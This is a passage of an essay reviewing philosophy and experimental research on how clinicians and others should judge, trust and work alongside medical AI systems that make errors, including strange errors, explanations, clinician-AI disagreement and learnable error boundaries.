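In *Response to our reviewers* (2021), Durán and Jongsma accept that their list of evidence is incomplete. They welcome a suggestion from another critic, Grote, that measures of a system's uncertainty could be added to it. They also agree that physicians do not need to become programmers, but say physicians must be able to judge whether an output is reasonable and whether the input data are good.

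Durán and Pozzi raise a harder case. An AI that is usually right about cancer tells one patient with cancer that they are healthy. The system still counts as reliable, so may the physician carry on as before? A reliabilist doesn't have to say yes, because each error is also evidence about the error rate. Suppose the Copenhagen team had begun with a 10% suspicion that something about its own patients made the program wrong on 40% of knees, instead of the 13% measured in validation. An error on the very first patient would raise that suspicion to

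(0.1 × 0.4) ÷ (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.13) ≈ 25%

After a hundred patients and 13 errors, one more error would barely change the estimated error rate. Clinicians can therefore reasonably worry more about an early error than a late one, whether or not anyone can explain it.

Durán and Jongsma stress that even a justified belief doesn't settle what to do. If a reliable algorithm finds that a preterm baby is at raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, some physicians would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups accept the prediction and put safety first. Véliz and colleagues reply that belief and action are harder to separate. Software that recommends chemotherapy may have built-in assumptions about how much pain a longer life is worth, and if the software is a black box, neither doctor nor patient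 can see them. A recommendation that looks like an error to the patient may then reflect a difference in values, which accuracy figures don't show.

### Trusting and forgiving a machine

In *Limits of Trust in Medical AI*, Hatherley compares a burglar who relies on a homeowner to leave the house at nine every Monday with a patient who trusts his doctor of 15 years. Both predict what someone will do, but only the patient would have a grievance if the prediction proved wrong. Hatherley's argument draws on several philosophical accounts of trust.

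1. Trusting someone takes more than predicting what they will do. It means counting on their goodwill, according to some philosophers, or holding them to an obligation, according to others.
2. An AI system has no goodwill and can't have obligations.
3. So people can rely on an AI system but can't trust it.

This is a claim about what trust properly is, so it doesn't contradict Lee and See, whose broader definition covers machines, or the surveys in which clinicians report trusting software.

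If Hatherley is right, nobody can forgive an AI either, because forgiving means giving up a grievance against someone who could have done better. Hatherley notes that when an AI's wrong diagnosis leads to an avoidable death, people look for someone to blame among the designers, the supervising clinician and the hospital. Durán and Pozzi make a similar point about feelings. We feel betrayed by a friend who gives away a secret but only disappointed by a light bulb that stops working, so we have no grievance against the bulb to give up.

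After an AI error, clinicians have to decide separately whether to keep using the system and whether to forgive the people behind it. The first decision depends on how likely the system is to fail again and how much harm that would do, and the second depends on what those people knew and did. A developer who missed an unforeseeable fault has a better claim to forgiveness than a hospital that used a tool designed for adults on children. Forgiving a colleague usually combines the two decisions, because a colleague who is sorry will probably be more careful next time. Software cannot show remorse, so the nearest equivalent is a tested repair.

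Mainz, in *Medical AI*, objects that at least one philosophical account allows AI to be trustworthy, that people mostly care whether medical AI is reliable anyway, and that trust doesn't by itself create obligations. Hatherley partly concedes the last point. A dermatologist has no duty to take out a friend's wisdom teeth just because the friend trusts them to do it. Doctors' duties seem to come from taking on a patient rather than from the patient's trust. This weakens one of Hatherley's two arguments for the conclusion, but the argument from goodwill remains.

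Durán and Pozzi survey several accounts according to which people can trust AI. Ferrario and colleagues think a physician trusts a system in a simple sense after checking it for a while, finding it good and no longer checking it. Nickel thinks trusting a system means giving it some discretion, while its makers have a duty to make it work properly. Ferrario and colleagues' account matters most for errors, because a physician who has stopped checking saves time but will probably miss the next mistake.

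The most damaging objection to Hatherley is that reliability is what matters. A patient whose cancer goes undetected gains little from the good intentions of whoever missed it. But Hatherley also worries about what happens if AI outperforms doctors and they become obliged to defer to it. Patients would then depend on something that cannot care about them, and error rates wouldn't measure that loss.

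### Errors no person would make

Researchers once altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that it looked unchanged, and an image classifier labelled it a gibbon with 99% confidence. Philosophers call a mistake like this a strange error. Its cause is something people can't see or would think irrelevant, and anyone who knew the right answer would find the machine's answer wildly wrong. Unaltered photographs can cause strange errors too. In medicine, a program that sorts brain scans into hundreds of conditions might label a tumour as meningitis because of a pattern that no radiologist would notice.

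The philosopher Paul Humphreys imagined a man called Roger who identifies cubes in photographs. Roger is nearly always right, but he occasionally says that a cube is a hippopotamus. Most people would doubt that Roger knows what a cube is, however high his score. If they are right, counting a machine's errors doesn't fully measure how far to believe it, which directly challenges reliabilism.

Strange errors also make it harder to blame anyone.

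1. People are to blame for a harm only if they foresaw it or neglected to do something that would have let them foresee it.
2. No known method lets anyone foresee which strange errors a model will make.
3. So some harms from strange errors are nobody's fault.

Patients harmed in this way would need compensation that doesn't depend on finding someone at fault. However, the second premise applies only to the particular error. Developers and hospitals know that such errors happen, so they can still be at fault for using a system with no check on its answers, or for failing to warn patients.

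Humphreys proposed a limit on how strange a model's errors can be. A model would count as reliable only if no input could produce an output further than a fixed distance from the truth. Scientists would set the distances between possible answers by judging how similar they are, so that an elephant is close to a hippopotamus and a cube is far from both. No finite amount of testing can prove that a model stays within such a limit. Enforcing it could also mean rejecting an accurate model with a few strange errors in favour of a less accurate one whose errors look familiar.

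Suppose an oncologist judges 950 of 1,000 patients correctly and an AI judges 990 correctly, but the AI's ten errors are bizarre. Choosing the oncologist means accepting 50 ordinary errors to avoid ten bizarre ones. Judged by harm alone, that makes sense only if a bizarre error does, on average, more than five times as much harm as an ordinary one. That might be true if the AI's errors send patients for the wrong treatment altogether, but ordinary errors can be fatal too.

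A strange error can be easier or harder to catch than an ordinary one. A radiologist who looks at the scan will reject an absurd answer immediately, but nothing about the scan prompts the radiologist to look. When the answer can't be checked yet, as with a forecast that a patient will deteriorate, an absurd answer looks like any other. An AI whose errors differ from a clinician's can also be more useful than one that makes the same errors. If a radiologist and an AI each miss 10% of cancers, the share that both miss is 1% if their errors are independent and 10% if they miss the same cancers.

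The best reason to worry about a strange error is that it casts doubt on the test results. If a program calls a cube a hippopotamus, it has probably been using some cue other than the cube's shape. That cue might be rare in the test images but common at another hospital, so the measured error rate might not apply there. A hospital has good reason to investigate a strange error more urgently than an ordinary one, especially if nobody else reads the scans. But if the program's error rate stays low on the hospital's own patients, and its strange errors do no more harm than other errors, their strangeness is a poor reason to reject the program.

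### Double standards

The Copenhagen staff would accept fewer errors from AI than from humans. Philosophers have argued more about a double standard for transparency. In *Two Reasons for Subjecting Medical AI Systems to Lower Standards than Humans* (2023), Mainz, Munch and Bjerring describe the two camps. Zerilli and colleagues want the same transparency standard for people and machines, while Günther and Kasirzadeh want a higher one for machines.

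The main argument for holding AI and doctors to the same standard is that human reasoning is opaque too. An experienced doctor may recognise an illness without being able to say how. According to The Psychologist, Bonezzi and colleagues think people object to opaque algorithms because they overestimate how well they understand human decisions. A doctor can at least answer questions, although the answers may be rationalisations. Scale is a stronger reason to ask more of machines, since a hidden flaw in one program can affect every hospital that uses it.

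Mainz and colleagues argue that it can be right to use an AI that is less accurate than people. They deliberately choose a hard case for their argument, in which the AI decides alone, the diseases are deadly, and the AI is compared with the best human who is reasonably available.

Their first reason is cost. They cite a study estimating that AI could save Singapore about $15 million a year on diabetic eye screening by 2050 without any loss of accuracy. Even if a cheaper system is slightly less accurate, a hospital may do more good overall by spending the savings elsewhere. But it matters how the hospital spends them. Many philosophers would object if it missed more stomach cancers in order to treat broken ankles slightly better, however many ankles it treated.

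The second reason is speed, which can matter more than accuracy when delay is dangerous and unnecessary treatment does little harm. Mainz and colleagues cite Sepsis Watch, a program that predicts sepsis a median of five hours before clinical signs appear. They also cite research in which each hour of delay raised the risk of death by about 8%. They then give hypothetical figures for 100 patients.

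| | Clinicians | Faster AI |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 80% |
| Missed cases, all fatal | 5 | 10 |
| False alarms | 5 | 10 |
| Deaths after a correct but late diagnosis | 10 | 0 |
| Total deaths | 15 | 10 |

The AI makes twice as many errors, but a third fewer patients die. The arithmetic is sound, but it depends on false alarms being nearly harmless. Mainz and colleagues say that antibiotics and fluids have no significant side effects for individual patients, whereas the physicians in Durán and Jongsma's example withhold antibiotics from preterm babies because of side effects. A hospital could also run the AI early and have clinicians examine everyone later, which could catch some of the ten cases the AI missed.

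It is also doubtful that this is a lower standard. The AI in the table is better than the clinicians when judged by how many patients survive. Mainz and colleagues have shown that accuracy can be a poor measure of what patients need, and a hospital that judged both people and machines by patients' health would reach the same decision. That standard also counts against the Copenhagen staff's lower limit for AI, unless AI errors do more harm or are harder to catch.

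### Explanations and false reassurance

A doctor who accepts a black box's result still has to explain the decision to the patient. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, describe a doctor who favours one treatment when an opaque but very accurate AI recommends another. If she sticks to her plan, she is choosing what is probably the worse treatment. If she switches, she abandons her own judgement without knowing what was wrong with it, and can tell the patient little more than that the AI recommended the other treatment.

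With a transparent AI, she might learn that the recommendation depended partly on the patient's ethnicity, look into it, and discover a genetic risk she had overlooked. Or she might find that the AI had made a false connection and reject its advice. Lim and colleagues conclude that hospitals have a reason to prefer transparent systems, though greater accuracy can outweigh it.

Durán and Jongsma think doctors can justify a decision to a patient by explaining what each treatment would involve, without explaining the algorithm. If the software ranks treatments by added years of life and the patient cares more about avoiding suffering, the patient needs to see the other suitable options. This approach works only if the doctor knows what the ranking is based on. That is part of the system's design, so a global explanation can supply it even when nobody can explain the individual output.

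Other critics think many explanations would leave doctors and patients worse off. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in 2021, as did Babic and colleagues, that explanations constructed after the fact give false reassurance.

1. A separate method often produces the explanation of a black box's answer after the black box has given it.
2. Such an explanation can be plausible without being faithful.
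3. So it can make people more confident in a wrong answer without giving them a better reason to believe it.

Mattioli and Pelillo (2026), in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, likewise warn that plausible but unfaithful explanations may create misplaced confidence. Experiments would have to test whether such explanations actually mislead clinicians. Lim and colleagues share this worry and compare software that invents justifications to a brilliant speaker whom a doctor hires to defend all her decisions. The speaker could defend bad decisions just as well, so the speeches give patients no reason to believe any particular decision is right.

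The two sides are closer than they seem, because Lim and colleagues defend only explanations that closely match how the model works, while the critics attack explanations that may not. Lim and colleagues discuss a case that shows why this match matters. An AI recommends palliative care over chemotherapy for a man called Hal, and the explanation is that he likes to play badminton. Hal has excellent grounds to contest the recommendation if the explanation is faithful to the model, but if it isn't, he may reject good advice because of a false account of how the AI reached it.

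Researchers still disagree about whether the most accurate systems can provide faithful explanations. Mattioli and Pelillo cite recent work in which models that people can interpret directly performed as well as the best black boxes. Lim and colleagues leave the question open. Language models' written reasons often failed the removal and hint tests, so they are not yet a sound basis for contesting or accepting a diagnosis.

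### When the clinician and the AI disagree

Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, imagine a 75-year-old patient with a small blood clot in the lung, kidney disease and a history of bleeding in the gut. An AI called PE-TER, which performs about as well as clinicians, recommends a full dose of blood thinners. Dr Parker, an experienced clinician, would rather monitor the patient closely without treatment. Untreated clots can kill, but blood thinners can cause serious bleeding, and the guidelines don't settle which risk is worse for this patient.

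Some philosophers think a clinician should defer to the AI, at least when it is more accurate. Pozzi and colleagues reply that PE-TER and Dr Parker have different evidence. The software can compare the patient with many similar ones, while Dr Parker can see that the patient is stable and hear about their bad experience with blood thinners. Accuracy is also only one consideration in choosing a treatment.

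Laws and guidelines, including the European Union's AI Act, emphasise that a person must be able to overrule the machine, but they rarely specify when a person should. Pozzi and colleagues warn that wrongly overruling a machine can do harm, but they found hardly any research on patients harmed because a clinician overruled a correct AI. Their example is a rollercoaster crash at the Alton Towers theme park that seriously injured five people after a human overrode a computerised safety system.

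A third proposal, from Kempt and Nagel, is to call in another doctor whenever the clinician and the AI disagree. Pozzi and colleagues object that this could delay urgent treatment, and that the second doctor might suggest yet another treatment. The objection about delay is weak in their own example, since the patient is stable and Dr Parker was planning to wait anyway.

Pozzi and colleagues recommend first finding out what the disagreement is about. Dr Parker may have information that PE-TER lacks, which would give her grounds to depart from its advice. Their recommendations may instead rest on the same facts but give different weight to the risk of bleeding, in which case the patient's view of that risk should count. Dr Parker might also repeat a test, or settle on a shorter course of blood thinners that takes PE-TER's advice into account without following it fully.

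This is sensible advice for choosing a treatment, where several answers may be defensible. It helps less with diagnosis, because a scan either shows a bleed or it doesn't, and the clinician can't compromise between the two. Following the advice also takes time and requires some idea of what the AI based its recommendation on. Pozzi and colleagues accept that opacity makes this harder, and suggest that evidence of reliability can help where explanations fail. They reject any standard procedure for all disagreements, so a hurried clinician has to work out much of the response alone.

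They also warn that agreement isn't necessarily safe, since a clinician and an AI can both be wrong. Kempt and Nagel's rule would never send such a case to a second doctor, so a hospital that wanted to catch these errors would have to get second opinions on some of the cases where the clinician and the AI agreed.

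## How people outside medicine react when a machine errs

Philosophers can argue about whether a clinician should keep believing a system after an error nobody can explain. Finding out whether an explanation changes what people do requires experiments. In the most direct test of the clinicians' claim, students at Cameron University in Oklahoma looked for camouflaged soldiers in photographs.

### The camouflaged soldier

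In *A Framework of Automation Use* (2001), Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues describe the task from their early experiments. Students viewed about 200 photographs of the terrain at Fort Sill, an army base, for about three quarters of a second each. About half showed a soldier. The experimenters told the students that a computer routine, the "contrast detector", scanned each photograph for contrasts that suggested a person. In one version of the task, the students saw the detector's verdict ("present" or "absent") first, then gave their own answer without a time limit.

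The instructions in another experiment warned students that the detector wasn't perfect, but before seeing it work, they expected it to make only about 14 errors in 200 photographs, or 7%. Students who expected advice from a previous participant instead predicted about 46 errors, or 23%. The Copenhagen hospital staff showed a similar gap, although they were setting limits rather than making predictions. Even a good detector soon disappoints people with expectations this high, because one that is right 90% of the time makes 20 errors in 200 photographs, about six more than the students expected.

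Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues then ran three studies of how trust in such an aid changes with experience (*The role of trust in automation reliance*, 2003). The students at first considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After they saw it make errors, they distrusted even a reliable aid, unless the experimenters had explained why it might err. Knowing why it might err made them trust the aid and rely on it more, even when it didn't deserve the trust.

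The result supports what clinicians say about themselves. An explanation made people more willing to keep using the aid, even though the aid was no more accurate than before. The studies measured trust and also reliance, which interviews about hypothetical software can't measure.

The same result is a warning, because the explanation worked for bad aids too. Knowing why a machine might err doesn't show how often it does. A contrast detector might mistake a shadow for a person, for example, whether it is right 90% of the time or 60%. A student who hears about the shadows understands the detector better but still can't judge whether to follow it.

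A little algebra shows what is at stake. Suppose a person who is right in a share *s* of cases follows an aid that is right in a share *a* of cases, and does so in a share *r* of cases chosen without regard to whether the aid is likely to be right. The person's overall accuracy is then

*r* × *a* + (1 − *r*) × *s*

If an explanation raises *r*, the share of cases in which a student follows the aid, the student's accuracy changes by the increase in *r* multiplied by (*a* − *s*), where *a* is the aid's accuracy and *s* is the student's accuracy alone. For example, a student who is right 75% of the time alone might follow the aid in 40% of cases without an explanation and 70% with one. If the aid is right 90% of the time, the explanation raises the student's accuracy from 81% to 85.5%. If the aid is right 60% of the time, the explanation lowers the student's accuracy by the same amount, from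 69% to 64.5%, even though the student's trust still goes up.

An explanation could do better than this if it helped people decide which of the detector's answers to follow. A student who knew that shadows caused false detections could check for a shadow whenever the detector reported a soldier. In the early version of the task, however, the photograph was gone by the time the student answered, so the student could not check it. A radiologist can keep looking at the scan, so an explanation has a better chance of being useful to a radiologist than to these students.

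### Algorithm aversion

The students' distrust of reliable aids resembles what Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) called algorithm aversion. In five studies, they had participants watch an algorithm make forecasts, a human make forecasts, both or neither. Participants then chose whether to tie their reward to the algorithm's future forecasts or the human's. Watching the algorithm lowered their confidence in it and made them more likely to choose the human, who was the worse forecaster, even when they had seen the algorithm do better. They lost confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a person who made the same mistake.

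Evidence of reliability may therefore not be enough to earn people's trust. The participants who watched both forecasters saw a record that favoured the algorithm, but it did not persuade them. Many of the Australian intensive care clinicians predicted that a system's record would win their trust, but people who see a record one forecast at a time also see every mistake.

Prahl and Van Swol (2016), in *The Computer Said I Should*, found a similar pattern when people received bad advice. According to ProcessOnline's *Humans less likely to return to an automated advisor once given bad advice* (2016), participants doing an unfamiliar task, forecasting schedules for hospital operating rooms, were less likely to return to an automated adviser than to a human one. Prahl concluded that people rapidly lose trust in automation and stop using it after a single error.

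People do not always change how they use a machine after it errs. Dzindolet and colleagues describe an experiment by Lee and Moray in which people ran a simulated orange juice plant for two hours a day over three days. Participants could switch each part of the plant between manual and automatic control, and one part failed periodically. They rarely switched during a session, even after a failure.

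People do not always punish machines more than humans for an error. In *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, Han and Ko (2025) gave 294 Korean adults three rounds of hypothetical investment advice from either a human expert or a software adviser. One bad recommendation reduced trust markedly, but the change in trust over the rounds did not differ significantly between the two advisers. In a separate experiment with 189 people, initial trust in identical advice was higher when it came from software (4.79 out of 7) than when it came from a human expert (4.44).

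Part of the disagreement probably comes from differences in what the experiments asked people to do. When students in the camouflage experiments saw the detector's answer before giving their own, they were wrong on 27% of the photographs it got wrong and 13% of those it got right. Dzindolet and colleagues took this as a sign that over-reliance was more common than under-reliance. In other experiments, students answered first and saw the detector's answer afterwards. At the end, they chose whether to be paid for their own correct answers or the detector's on ten random photographs, at 50 cents in cafeteria coupons per correct answer. Even among students who had learned that the detector was far more accurate than they were, 81% chose their own answers.

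People relied on the detector while working through the photographs but rejected it when using it meant handing over every decision. The two set-ups differed in both the order of events and the choice people faced, so it isn't clear which difference mattered more. Dietvorst and colleagues had people choose between forecasters, which resembles the complete handover. Clinicians decide case by case, often with the AI's answer already on the screen. Research on algorithm aversion may therefore exaggerate how readily clinicians will abandon a tool after an error and provide little evidence of how often they will accept a tool's wrong answer.

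### Control is different from understanding

The three researchers who named algorithm aversion later found a way to reduce it. People were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even if only slightly.

The main benefit of letting people slightly adjust an algorithm's forecasts is that they agree to use the algorithm, because small adjustments can't improve accuracy much. For example, an algorithm's forecasts of exam scores might be off by 15 points on average, and a person's by 20. If people could move each of the algorithm's forecasts by up to 2 points, its average error would fall to 13 points at best and rise to 17 at worst, which is still lower than the person's.

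Either control or understanding can make people more tolerant of a machine's errors, even without the other. People who adjust a forecast don't need to know how the algorithm works, when it fails or how reliable it is, and the students who learned why their aid might err could not change what it did. A clinician who asks for an explanation may therefore partly want the freedom to disagree.

The camouflage students' written reasons for keeping to their own answers also suggest motives that an explanation would not address. In one experiment, 23% said they trusted the detector less than themselves. When the detector had made about as many errors as the student, 71% noted that relying on it would not earn them more. Others felt morally obliged to rely on themselves, and one wrote that it seemed fairer for the coupons to reflect their own performance. Dzindolet and colleagues suspect that relying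 on oneself also gives an illusion of control.

Clinicians already have more control than these students, because they can overrule the software. This may not reassure them enough to tolerate its errors, because the mock-jury experiments suggest that overruling an AI can count against a radiologist in court. Control also protects against errors only if people know when to use it.

### Warning before an error and explaining afterwards

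Designers can warn people about a machine's failures in advance or explain a failure afterwards. One driving-simulator experiment tested advance warning with 47 people, who rated their trust in an automated car from 1 to 7 after each stretch of a motorway drive. For 23 of them, the car malfunctioned partway through the drive and switched to a safe mode. Twelve of the 23 had learned beforehand that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a truck, could confuse the sensors, and had experienced a malfunction in a practice drive. The other 11 knew only that a safe mode existed.

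| Drivers whose car malfunctioned | Trust before the malfunction | Just after | One stretch later | End of the drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detailed warning | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 | 5.96 |
| Warning and practice | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 | 5.90 |

Trust dipped significantly among the unwarned drivers but not among the warned ones. The warning also did not measurably lower trust at the outset. Across the whole experiment, people who had received it rated their trust at 5.19 before the main drive, compared with 5.33 for the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. This should somewhat reassure developers who worry that admitting to faults will put users off.

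The evidence is slight. Each group had so few drivers that a significant dip in trust in one, but not the other, doesn't establish that the groups differed. The warned drivers also practised, so either the warning or the practice could have helped. The unwarned drivers had almost regained their earlier trust one stretch later, so any dip the warning prevented would have passed by itself. Because the drivers only rated their trust, the results don't show whether the warned ones were better prepared to take over from the car.

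Han and Ko tested explanations after an error. Participants whose adviser gave bad advice in the second round saw their investment lose money and rated their trust. Half of them then received an explanation before the third round. It listed falling biotechnology shares, global interest rates and a portfolio concentrated in too few investments as causes, and included advice to diversify. The explanation mostly covered why the market went down, with little about how the software reaches its recommendations.

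Han and Ko conclude that the explanation repaired trust, because trust rose significantly more between the second and third rounds among people who received the explanation. But the average trust levels at the start and end make this conclusion hard to accept.

| Experience in the second round | Trust in round 1 | Trust in round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Bad advice, then an explanation | 4.50 | 4.75 |
| Bad advice, no explanation | 4.55 | 4.73 |
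| Good advice | 4.60 | 4.88 |

The two groups that received bad advice started and finished with almost the same level of trust. If the group given an explanation recovered more, its trust must have fallen further in round 2. That group gave its round 2 ratings before it saw the explanation, so the explanation can't have caused the deeper fall. It may have helped people regain trust, but the group without one regained trust just as fully after a single further round of advice.

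Explaining a machine's decisions may do even less for trust. The U.S. Army's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* describes an experiment in which participants watched teams of soldiers and robots. The robot always explained its actions, and in some trials it also gave the reasoning behind them. Occasionally it misunderstood the situation and did the wrong thing. The robot's reliability determined how much participants trusted it and how reliable they expected it to be in future, whether or not it had shared its reasoning.

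This can be reconciled with the camouflage result, because the robot's extra reasoning covered why it was doing something, while the camouflage explanation gave reasons the aid might make mistakes. People who have just seen a mistake may care much more about why it happened. But the experiments differ in too many other ways to prove this, and every participant in the robot experiment received at least some explanation.

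None of these experiments compared a warning directly with a later explanation. A warning arrives while people can still act on it, by watching for white trucks or checking for shadows. It also lowers expectations, so the first error is less surprising. A later explanation can be more specific about what went wrong, but it comes too late for that patient or that investment, and someone can usually construct one for any error. However, developers can only warn of failures they know about, so they couldn't have warned anyone about a strange error like the panda that a classifier labelled as a gibbon.

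### Errors by generative AI

Most of this research used machines that gave a yes-or-no verdict or a number. Generative AI, which produces text and images, performs more unevenly and can fail at a task people find easy after succeeding at a hard one. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested how 577 American adults react to this pattern.

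Participants first watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams from written prompts. It failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, writing the prompts themselves and earning $0.50 for each success. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under these rules, the best bid is whatever the attempt is worth to the bidder. Someone who expects success with probability *p* and doesn't mind risk should bid *p* × $0.50, so dividing a bid by $0.50 roughly measures that person's confidence.

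| Failures seen in ten attempts | Success rate seen | Average bid | Chance of success implied by the bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | $0.27 | 54% |
| 3 | 70% | $0.24 | 48% |
| 5 | 50% | $0.21 | 42% |

Participants who saw more errors bid less, but even those who had seen the tool fail half the time were still willing to pay for it. Between the top and bottom rows, the success rate that people saw fell by 40 percentage points, while the implied confidence fell by only 12. Participants who had seen a single failure were already cautious, perhaps because they disliked risk or doubted their own prompts.

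Anthis and colleagues expected failures on simple diagrams to do more damage than failures on hard ones, because they make a tool look unpredictable. Earlier studies, including a 2025 paper by Raux and Dreyfuss, had found that people think a system is less accurate when it fails at something easy. In this experiment, the average bid was $0.23 after easy failures and $0.25 after hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. In a questionnaire, however, easy failures made people rate AI as slightly less useful to them on average. In an exploratory analysis, five easy failures also reduced bids more than five hard ones among people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI.

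A tool that draws a complex chart but fails at a row of three boxes is a mild version of Roger, who identifies cubes but occasionally sees a hippopotamus. On average, such errors did not put people off using the tool measurably more than ordinary errors did. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept a strange pattern of errors if they can see it clearly. Their results can't confirm this, because they didn't vary how visible the pattern was and both patterns in their experiment were about equally easy to see. Experiments on learning an AI's error pattern test the idea more directly.

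### What carries over to clinicians

The students, investors and simulated drivers had little expertise in what the machine was doing. Knowledge may affect how people react, since Han and Ko found that participants with more financial literacy lost trust more sharply after the error and recovered more strongly. Clinicians may likewise respond more strongly to evidence for or against a system. They also have more reason to prefer their own judgement. Dzindolet and colleagues argue that reliance depends on how people think the machine compares with them, so making it more reliable won't increase its use until they believe it is better than they are. Ignoring a machine is under-reliance only if the machine is better than the person using it, so a specialist who ignores an inferior detector is relying on it appropriately.

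Clinicians' errors also have far more serious consequences than the loss of a cafeteria coupon. Dzindolet and colleagues predict that people facing severe penalties will make more effort themselves and use automation less, and they mention Gulf War soldiers who said they had turned off their automated systems. The Atlanta clinicians, who trusted AI less for sicker patients, seem to fit this prediction. A heavy workload, however, makes people rely on automation more. In an experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, people over-relied on an automated monitor only when they had two manual tasks to do at the same time. Clinicians on a busy ward usually have more than two other tasks.

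Most of these experiments ended within an hour or so, whereas a hospital may use the same program for years. Over that time, clinicians can learn a tool's true error rate, and one early mistake should matter less as the record grows. But familiarity can also make people careless. Parasuraman and colleagues found that people relied too much on automation whose reliability stayed constant, even when it was right only about 56% of the time, and were more careful when its reliability fluctuated. The reliability of locked medical AI is closer to constant, at least while the patients stay the same.

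The largest difference may be feedback. The investors learned of their loss at once, while a radiologist may not hear about a missed cancer for a year, if ever. Suppose a program reads 1,000 scans, raises 40 false alarms and misses 10 cancers that the radiologist also overlooks. The radiologist may recognise most of the false alarms the same day but hear about only two of the missed cancers in the following year. The false alarms will shape their trust far more than the misses, although the misses do more harm. A good explanation of the false alarms might persuade the radiologist to keep using the program, but it would not reveal the other eight cancers.

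## Why predictable errors matter to a human-AI team

A radiologist who hears about only two of a program's ten missed cancers can't learn much from the misses. It would help more to know in advance which scans the program tends to misread, so the radiologist can check those again. The line between the cases a program gets right and those it gets wrong is its error boundary. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, argue that a person and an AI together will outperform the better of the two working alone only if they can allow for each other's weaknesses, which requires the person to have some idea of where the AI's error boundary is.

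Psychologists call a user's picture of a system a mental model. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reviewed 88 studies and found that researchers use the term in many ways. Here it means only a user's belief about when the system is right. A radiologist who knows that a fracture-detection program fails on X-rays taken through a plaster cast has a good mental model, even if nobody can explain how the program reads any X-ray.

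### What makes an error boundary learnable

Suppose a program predicts which patients will soon be back in hospital, and it is wrong about older patients with high blood pressure but right about everyone else. A doctor can learn this as one rule with two features, age and blood pressure. If the program is also wrong about younger patients with low blood pressure, the doctor must discover and remember two rules. Bansal and colleagues call the boundary between a program's correct and incorrect predictions parsimonious when it has a short description.

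Randomness makes a program's error boundary harder to learn. If a program is wrong about 90% of young patients with low blood pressure rather than all of them, a doctor who has learned to distrust it for these patients will sometimes be misled. Bansal and colleagues give three causes of this randomness. Developers may have kept the model simple and accepted some errors near the boundary. The doctor and the program may have different information, for example when the doctor knows that a patient skips their tablets and the program has the latest test results. And some outcomes are partly a matter of chance. An explanation could help when information differs, by showing the doctor a feature they couldn't otherwise see, but no display can remove chance from the outcomes.

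Errors are also harder to predict when each case has more features, because a doctor who sees 30 facts about each patient has to consider far more possible rules for when the AI fails than one who sees three. Strange errors, like Roger calling a cube a hippopotamus, are the hardest to anticipate.

### The assembly-line game

To test these ideas, Bansal and colleagues built a game in which objects of different shapes, colours and sizes pass along an assembly line. An AI called Marvin labels each object as defective or not. The player can accept Marvin's label or press a "compute" button, which always gives the right answer. Accepting a correct label earns 4 cents, accepting a wrong one costs 16 cents, and computing earns nothing. The game assigns the true labels at random, so players can't learn to spot defects themselves and can only learn to recognise when Marvin is likely to be wrong.

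If Marvin has a chance *p* of being right about an object, accepting the label earns on average

4*p* − 16(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 16 cents

This is positive only when *p* is above 0.8. In a companion paper by Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Marvin starts out right exactly 80% of the time. A player who accepts everything therefore earns nothing on average, and so does a player who computes everything. A player who knows exactly when Marvin errs accepts only the correct 80% of labels and averages 3.2 cents a round, all of which comes from knowing the error boundary.

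The same reasoning applies on a ward. If wrongly accepting an AI's answer does *k* times as much harm as rightly accepting one does good, accepting is worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds *k* ÷ (*k* + 1). In the game, *k* is 4. For a decision in which *k* is 99, the clinician would need to be more than 99% sure, so an overall accuracy of 95% wouldn't justify accepting any answer unless the clinician could tell which were more likely to be right.

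On average, players came closer to the best strategy over the rounds. One player, whose Marvin failed on small circles, first learned to override it on small red circles. The player then made a mistake on small blue ones, learned about those, and made another mistake on a red one before working out that colour was irrelevant. Players scored higher when one rule described Marvin's errors than when two did, and they generally scored lower when they could see more features of each object.

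Players improved more slowly when Marvin's errors were random within the group where it usually failed, and they hardly improved at all when errors also occurred outside the group. In the second case, Marvin was wrong on 85% of the objects in the group and 15% of those outside it, and players' decisions stayed close to 50% correct. Errors outside the group also make the boundary less valuable to someone who has learned it. Marvin was right 85% of the time there, so accepting a label earned an average of 20 × 0.85 − 16 = 1 cent instead of 4.

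The game made learning easier because players, unlike most radiologists, found out at once whether the AI had been right. Bansal and colleagues also excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of their online workers to remove people who weren't really trying, but some of those excluded may have been honest players who never found the rule. The compute button, unlike a clinician, never made mistakes. There is little other evidence to compare with these results, and *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a human-factors study of error patterns, still notes that few researchers have compared one pattern of AI errors with another.

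### When the less accurate system makes the better team

In a hypothetical example, two systems each assess the same 1,000 patients. System A makes 100 errors, all within a recognisable group of 150 patients. System B makes only 50, but nobody can predict where they will occur. A clinician who is right 85% of the time assesses the 150 patients in System A's group and follows the system for everyone else. The clinician gets 15% of the 150 wrong, so the team makes about 23 errors. With System B, the clinician cannot tell which patients to take over, so all 50 errors remain.

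The clinician catches none of System B's errors because a clinician who can't tell when the system is wrong does best by always accepting its answer. System B is right 95% of the time and the clinician 85%. If the question has a yes-or-no answer and their errors are independent, they will disagree on about 185 of the 1,000 patients, and the system will be right in 142 or 143 of those cases.

System A's advantage depends on several assumptions:

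- The clinician must be good enough at the cases the system gets wrong. With System A, the team makes fewer than 50 errors only if the clinician is right about more than two thirds of the group. Patients who confuse a program may well confuse people too, so 85% could be optimistic.
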